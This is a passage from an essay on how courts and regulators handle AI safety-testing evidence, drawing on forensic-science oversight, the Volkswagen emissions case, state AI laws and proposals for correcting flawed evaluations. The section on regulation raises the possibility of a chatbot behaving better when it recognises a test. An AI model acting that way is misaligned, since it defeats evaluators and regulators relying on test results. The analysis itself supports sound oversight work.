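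The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public sentence would have concluded that the models were below that threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

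A news report then dropped the qualifications from METR's own estimate. The doubled pace in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied only to well-specified tasks, and by Brinsa's account neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised the team. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted the limit to well-specified tasks and replaced METR's longer baseline period with a single year. An expert who relies on a news account of an evaluation can unknowingly repeat such changes under oath.

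### Three ways to report 300 clean replies

The developer in the worked case might sum up its test for the jury like this:

> Extensive testing found no evidence that our chatbot gives unsafe medical advice.

A lawyer could defend each phrase separately, but together they mislead. "Our chatbot" includes the version the injured man used, which nobody tested. "Medical advice" covers far more than 300 questions about medicines, and "extensive" wrongly suggests that the staff tried conversations as long as his.

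An accurate version is longer:

> Our staff wrote questions about medicines and used them in 300 short conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. Our scorer marked no reply unsafe. A chatbot that failed in more than about 10 of every 1,000 such conversations would rarely produce this result, if the questions were independent and the scorer missed no unsafe replies. We did not test long conversations or the version the plaintiff used.

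This wording gives the developer credit for what it did. It states the limit as a count and explains it by describing how a bad chatbot would perform on the test, which avoids the prosecutor's fallacy. If the records show that the 300 questions were really 30 questions in ten wordings each, the developer must be ready to replace the limit of 10 with one as high as 95.

The third version would please a cautious company lawyer:

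> The results are consistent with the chatbot being safe, but no test can establish how it will behave.

The results are consistent with an unsafe chatbot too, just as a hair "consistent with" the defendant's is consistent with many other people's. The sentence also leaves out what the test did show. If the conversations were independent and the scoring sound, a chatbot that failed one time in 50 would get through all 300 without a failure only about once in 400 attempts, so the test is good evidence against a failure rate that high in short conversations. A developer could use wording this weak to hide bad results, because "no test can establish how it will behave" would still be true if the staff had found 20 unsafe replies.

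The man's expert has to meet the same standard. Suppose a replay of his saved chat produces harmful advice in 600 of 1,000 replies. The expert can say that this version of the chatbot gave harmful advice 60 percent of the time at that point in that conversation. Saying simply that the chatbot gives harmful advice 60 percent of the time would be as wrong as anything in the developer's first wording.

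Lawyers for both sides should ask the judge to approve the wording before trial and to hold them to it in closing argument, where Tribble's jury heard the figure of one chance in 10 million.

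## Regulating evaluation evidence and correcting it later

When a developer reports a test result to a regulator, it picks the test, runs it and writes the summary. No judge approves the wording, and agency staff read it without an opposing expert to point out what is missing. The rules of evidence, including the proposed Rule 707, do not bind the agency. Regulators can revisit a decision more easily than a court can, but they have to suspect a problem first.

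American car makers work under a similar arrangement, testing the exhaust of their own new models and sending the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats only some of the tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it, and the agency approved them year after year. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, more than six years after it began selling the cars. A chatbot that behaves better when it recognises a test could get past a regulator in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

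### Oversight bodies for forensic science

The Texas legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005, after serious failures at the Houston police laboratory. The commission's authority includes complaints of professional negligence or misconduct and the accreditation of laboratories, according to its *Cavazos Final Report*. The commission does not decide whether anyone is guilty. Texas law keeps its written reports out of evidence, so a lawyer who wants to use its findings needs an expert who can testify to the same facts.

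Politics disrupted its first big investigation, into the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004 for setting a house fire that killed his three daughters. A fire scientist hired by the commission concluded that the original investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. In 2009, two days before the commission was due to discuss his report, Governor Rick Perry replaced three of its members, and the meeting did not take place. The attorney general later ruled that the commission could not investigate evidence that experts had examined before the commission existed. The commission still published recommendations on fire investigation, and the state fire marshal joined a review of old arson convictions.

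Since then the commission has had more effect. In 2016 it recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until research supported them. Its audit that year led the Austin police to close their DNA laboratory. Texas laboratories must also report their own serious mistakes. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Commission Investigative Reports*, a public list, includes both laboratories' own disclosures, such as one about seized drugs in Harris County, and complaints from outsiders. According to the commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), staff were working with laboratories to put the corrective action report for each case into an online database. These records show which problems were discovered, but not how many errors the commission prevented. AI developers have no comparable place to report a faulty evaluation, what caused it and how it was fixed.

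England had a Forensic Science Regulator for more than a decade before Parliament gave the post legal powers in 2021. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of parliamentary debates, the regulator can now act when there is reason to believe that forensic work is creating a substantial risk to the course of justice. A statutory code of practice has set the required standards since October 2023. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* sets out how practitioners should declare whether they met it. A court may take a failure to comply into account but does not have to exclude the evidence. A similar declaration in a system card would show a judge which standard the testers had followed and which parts they had skipped.

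The US federal government relied on a purely advisory body, the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Justice Department and NIST set up in 2013. Its members included scientists, judges, laboratory directors, and lawyers from both sides. It adopted more than 40 documents, including one objecting to the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". In April 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions let its charter expire. The Justice Department moved the work in-house, so it now both employs federal prosecutors and writes the rules on what many of their experts may say. Politicians interfered with the Texas commission too, but it was established by statute and survived.

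### What accreditation certifies

Courts and lawyers often treat accreditation as proof that a laboratory's results are sound. To accredit a laboratory, outside assessors visit it and compare its equipment, training, records and procedures with a standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. In Britain the national accreditation body, UKAS, also assesses laboratories against the regulator's code (UKAS, *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice*). The standard requires laboratories to validate their methods, but assessors mostly check that a laboratory has a validation record and follows its own procedure. They do not run the controlled studies that would show whether the method works. PCAST concluded that accreditation cannot replace such studies.

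The Austin laboratory was accredited and had passed outside audits. Its analysts used an estimate of how much DNA a sample contained to decide which peaks on a DNA chart they could trust, and the Texas commission found that this rule lacked scientific support. An assessor who checked only whether the analysts followed their rule would have passed them. Accreditation is also weak protection against dishonesty. In 2017 British police began reviewing more than 10,000 toxicology results from an accredited laboratory, Randox Testing Services in Manchester, over suspected data manipulation.

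Accreditation is still good evidence that a laboratory has procedures and keeps records. The Massachusetts state laboratory where the chemist Annie Dookhan faked drug tests had no accreditation, and assessors might have asked why one person processed so many samples. A lawyer should also read the legal definitions closely. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the Texas Forensic Science Commission* defines an accredited field as one whose method the commission has "validated or approved", and approval may involve less than validation.

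### Who has to test AI systems, and who checks

The five rules below are the main ones that apply to developers of the most powerful models. Under each, the developer does most of the testing itself.

| Rule | Outside check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary code; the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
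| California, SB 53 | None required, but the developer must disclose the role of any outside evaluator | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No audit required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | External auditor | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

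The European code comes closest to addressing what a test measures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise evaluations with internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the underlying duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

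California relies on disclosure. National Law Review reports that large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and must send further summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. An earlier draft, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, would also have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a start date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not include them.

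New York also dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the bill as introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the state's public records law does not cover the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That exemption does not by itself protect the company's own copy from a subpoena.

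New York may still get some independent testing. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems itself and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. According to the same report, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the city council in October, and none could promise to hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

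Only Illinois requires audits by law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so a litigant should ask for that version.

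Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a step from self-reported compliance to independent verification. It is a real step, but the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards," as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. Suppose a similar law covered medical advice, and a developer's framework promised 300 short test conversations before each release. An auditor could confirm that staff ran them every time and truthfully report full compliance, although nobody had tested a long conversation.

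The state laws would not help the injured man anyway, because they concern catastrophic risk. In Illinois that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, crimes a model commits without supervision, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of patients one at a time would fall outside the definition. Lawyers should check the current text of each statute, since summaries go out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the statute as quoted by Bot Mutiny sets it at more than 50.

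### The White House accord

Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

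On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

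The auditor has to assess whether the controls work, but could do that conscientiously without ever asking whether the company's safety tests predict how its models treat users. The standards for those controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may also start work before the standards are settled.

The federal government also reviews advanced models before release under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. If a company tells a jury that its model passed federal review, the other side will need to know what the reviewers tested. Without the framework, the jury should not treat the review as evidence about medical advice.

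### When testing becomes a defence

Some laws give developers credit for testing. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for certain prohibited uses of AI if it finds the violation itself, for example through adversarial testing. Only the attorney general can sue under that law. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, contained a similar defence for companies that found and fixed violations. Both defences reward companies for finding problems, which encourages harder tests.

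Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots sets stricter requirements for the test itself. To use the defence, a supplier must have a written policy that includes testing the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This at least compares the chatbot with something known, though the supplier still designs the test.

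The danger is greater when a clean result protects the company from lawsuits. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would in its original form have given developers certified by private bodies a defence in personal injury suits. Michigan went further with medicines, and from 1996 barred most suits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved. Residents who blamed heart attacks on Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, had almost no way to sue. Legislators repealed the protection in 2023. Drug approval involves large controlled trials, a much harder test than any that American law now requires for chatbots.

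A weak test also becomes easier to pass if a company can repeat it. Suppose a law protected any chatbot that got through 300 independent conversations without a failure. A model that fails in one conversation out of a hundred would pass about 5 percent of the time. If the company could draw fresh questions and try again, reporting only the clean run, it would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, without improving the model. Any such law should therefore require a record of every run and limit the protection to the version and kind of use the company tested. Under those terms, the developer in the worked case would get no protection, because the injured man used an untested version in a long conversation.

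A judge can give testing fair credit without a statute. A careful test is evidence that the company took care, and the jury can weigh it against what the company left out. A statutory defence, however, can end the case before a jury hears what was left out.

### Reopening convictions in Texas

Courts dislike reopening final judgments, and prisoners convicted on bad science once had few ways to challenge their convictions. A 2013 Texas law, Article 11.073 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, allows a new challenge when relevant scientific evidence was not available at trial or contradicts the science the state relied on. The prisoner must show that they would probably not have been convicted if the new evidence had been presented at trial. Legislators amended the law in 2015 to make clear that it also covers cases in which an expert has changed their opinion. The Louisiana law that Jimmie Duncan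 used is harder to satisfy because it requires clear and convincing evidence.

The Texas law has helped some people. Steven Mark Chaney left prison in 2015 after 28 years, when a dentist withdrew bite-mark testimony against him, and the state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018. But Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit that represents people on death row, counted 74 decided applications in the law's first ten years, and only 15 succeeded. Most of those 15 involved DNA, and none came from a death-row prisoner. This suggests that a right to reopen a case helps people most when they already have a strong new test, though the count doesn't show how many of the other 59 applicants deserved to win.

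### The Massachusetts dismissals

Massachusetts had to correct thousands of cases because Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the state drug laboratory in Boston, identified some samples by looking at them and reported that she had tested them. Supervisors learned in June 2011 that she had taken samples without authorisation, and police arrested her in September 2012. No existing record linked her tests to the people convicted on them, so the state then spent about a year compiling a list of more than 40,000 people she might have affected.

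In 2014 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that defendants could rely on a presumption of serious government misconduct if the chemist Annie Dookhan had signed their drug certificates, because nobody could prove which samples she had faked. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show that they would probably have gone to trial had they known about the misconduct, which meant thousands of separate hearings.

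Prosecutors eventually wrote to about 20,000 people whose cases involved the chemist Annie Dookhan, but Massachusetts's highest court found the letters wholly inadequate because they did not give people enough information to decide what to do. In January 2017 the court refused to dismiss every case at once, but gave prosecutors 90 days to say which ones they could still prove without her work. That April they dropped more than 21,000 cases, nearly six years after supervisors caught her misconduct. In a second scandal, the chemist Sonja Farak had used drugs taken from the Amherst state laboratory. State lawyers withheld records showing how long she had done so, which a judge called a fraud on the court. In 2018 the highest court ordered the dismissal of thousands more convictions.

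Shifting the work to prosecutors finally got the cases moving. Until then, each defendant had to hear about the problem, understand a letter and find a lawyer.

### Who has to tell whom

Duties to notify vary by state even in criminal law. Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, a prosecutor who learns of new, credible and material evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent must disclose it promptly, but not every state has adopted that rule. Texas law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the defendant even if they find it after the trial.

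A developer's duty to correct its evidence in a civil case mostly ends with the case. During a federal suit, Rule 26(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to correct material errors in what it has disclosed. A lawyer who learns that evidence they offered was false must take steps to correct the problem, and may have to tell the judge. After judgment, the losing party can ask the court to reopen the case because of new evidence or the other side's fraud, but normally only within a year. The time limit does not apply to fraud on the court itself, which is very hard to prove.

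Suppose the jury finds for the developer, partly because of its 300 clean conversations. Fifteen months later, an engineer discovers that the scorer had marked as safe every reply it failed to read. If nobody at the company knew this during the trial, it is probably too late for the injured man to challenge the verdict. If the engineer had discovered the error a week before the verdict, the company would have had to disclose it.

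The regulatory rules are weaker still. In Illinois, a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident "may" amend its report. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception makes sense for penalties, since no one should be fined for an honest mistake, but a separate duty to correct the mistake would be easy to add.

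### What correcting an AI result would involve

Software companies already tell customers about security flaws, and a notice withdrawing an evaluation could work in much the same way. It would need to state:

1. which result is wrong, and which model versions and documents it appears in
2. what went wrong, when the company found out and who found it
3. the corrected figure, or a statement that no reliable figure exists
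4. every court and regulator that received the original.

The last item depends on keeping a list from the start. Massachusetts spent a year reconstructing one. A developer that files a result with a court or an agency could add it to the list that same day, and its lawyers probably already have most of the information.

A workable rule might require notice of an error only when the corrected result would no longer support the claim the company made from the original. In the worked case, the 60 leaked questions barely changed the upper limit on the failure rate, and no court would reopen a judgment over that. But if the 300 questions were really 30 questions in ten wordings each, the limit could be nearly ten times as high, and a court that had relied on the lower figure should be told.

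Regulators could reconsider their decisions when they receive a notice. The choice is harder for courts. A person in prison has a stronger claim to a reopened case than someone who lost a damages suit, and both companies and plaintiffs need judgments to be final at some point. A reasonable compromise would start the one-year period when the developer publishes the correction, set an outer limit of perhaps five years, and still require the man to show that the error probably mattered. Legislators would have to change the rules to allow this. Until they do, lawyers can write similar protection into settlements, such as a sum that increases if the developer later withdraws the evaluation it relied on.

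A presumption like the one in the Dookhan cases would suit a developer that had destroyed its transcripts or hidden its bad runs. It would be too harsh for a developer that reported its own mistake, because companies would then have a reason not to look for mistakes.

### The case against fixed standards, and a reply

Critics of detailed AI rules say that standards written now would soon be out of date. For this reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by making developers disclose what they do. Forensic science has an example that supports them. In 1992 a National Academies committee worried that laboratories were overstating how rare DNA profiles were, because allele frequencies differ between ethnic groups. It recommended a cautious calculation that used the highest frequency found in any major group and never went below a fixed minimum. Four years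 later, after lawyers had argued over the method in courts across the country, a second committee found it unnecessary.

AI tests can become outdated faster than that. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified 18 months after helping to release it. If a statute had required that test, developers would have had to keep reporting a score that no longer meant much, and some would have trained their models to raise it.

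Cost is also a fair objection. Audits need scarce skilled people, and the expense would burden a small company more than Google. The American laws deal with this partly by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Regulators can also drop requirements, as England did when version 2 of its forensic code removed the duty to comply for some activities that still lacked a suitable regulatory model (UK government, 2025).

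These objections are strong against naming a particular benchmark or pass mark in a statute, but much weaker against requiring developers to record every run, state the version tested, give an error rate for the scorer and correct results that turn out to be wrong. Those duties would have made sense for a fingerprint laboratory in 1980 and will probably make sense for whatever replaces today's chatbots. If a regulator needs to name a test, the rule can expire after a year or two, so that someone has to check that the test still works before renewing the rule.

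Transparency alone also depends on someone reading what companies publish. FBI hair examiners gave their exaggerated testimony in open court, but the transcripts sat in files for decades before the Bureau agreed in 2012 to have them reviewed and the errors counted.
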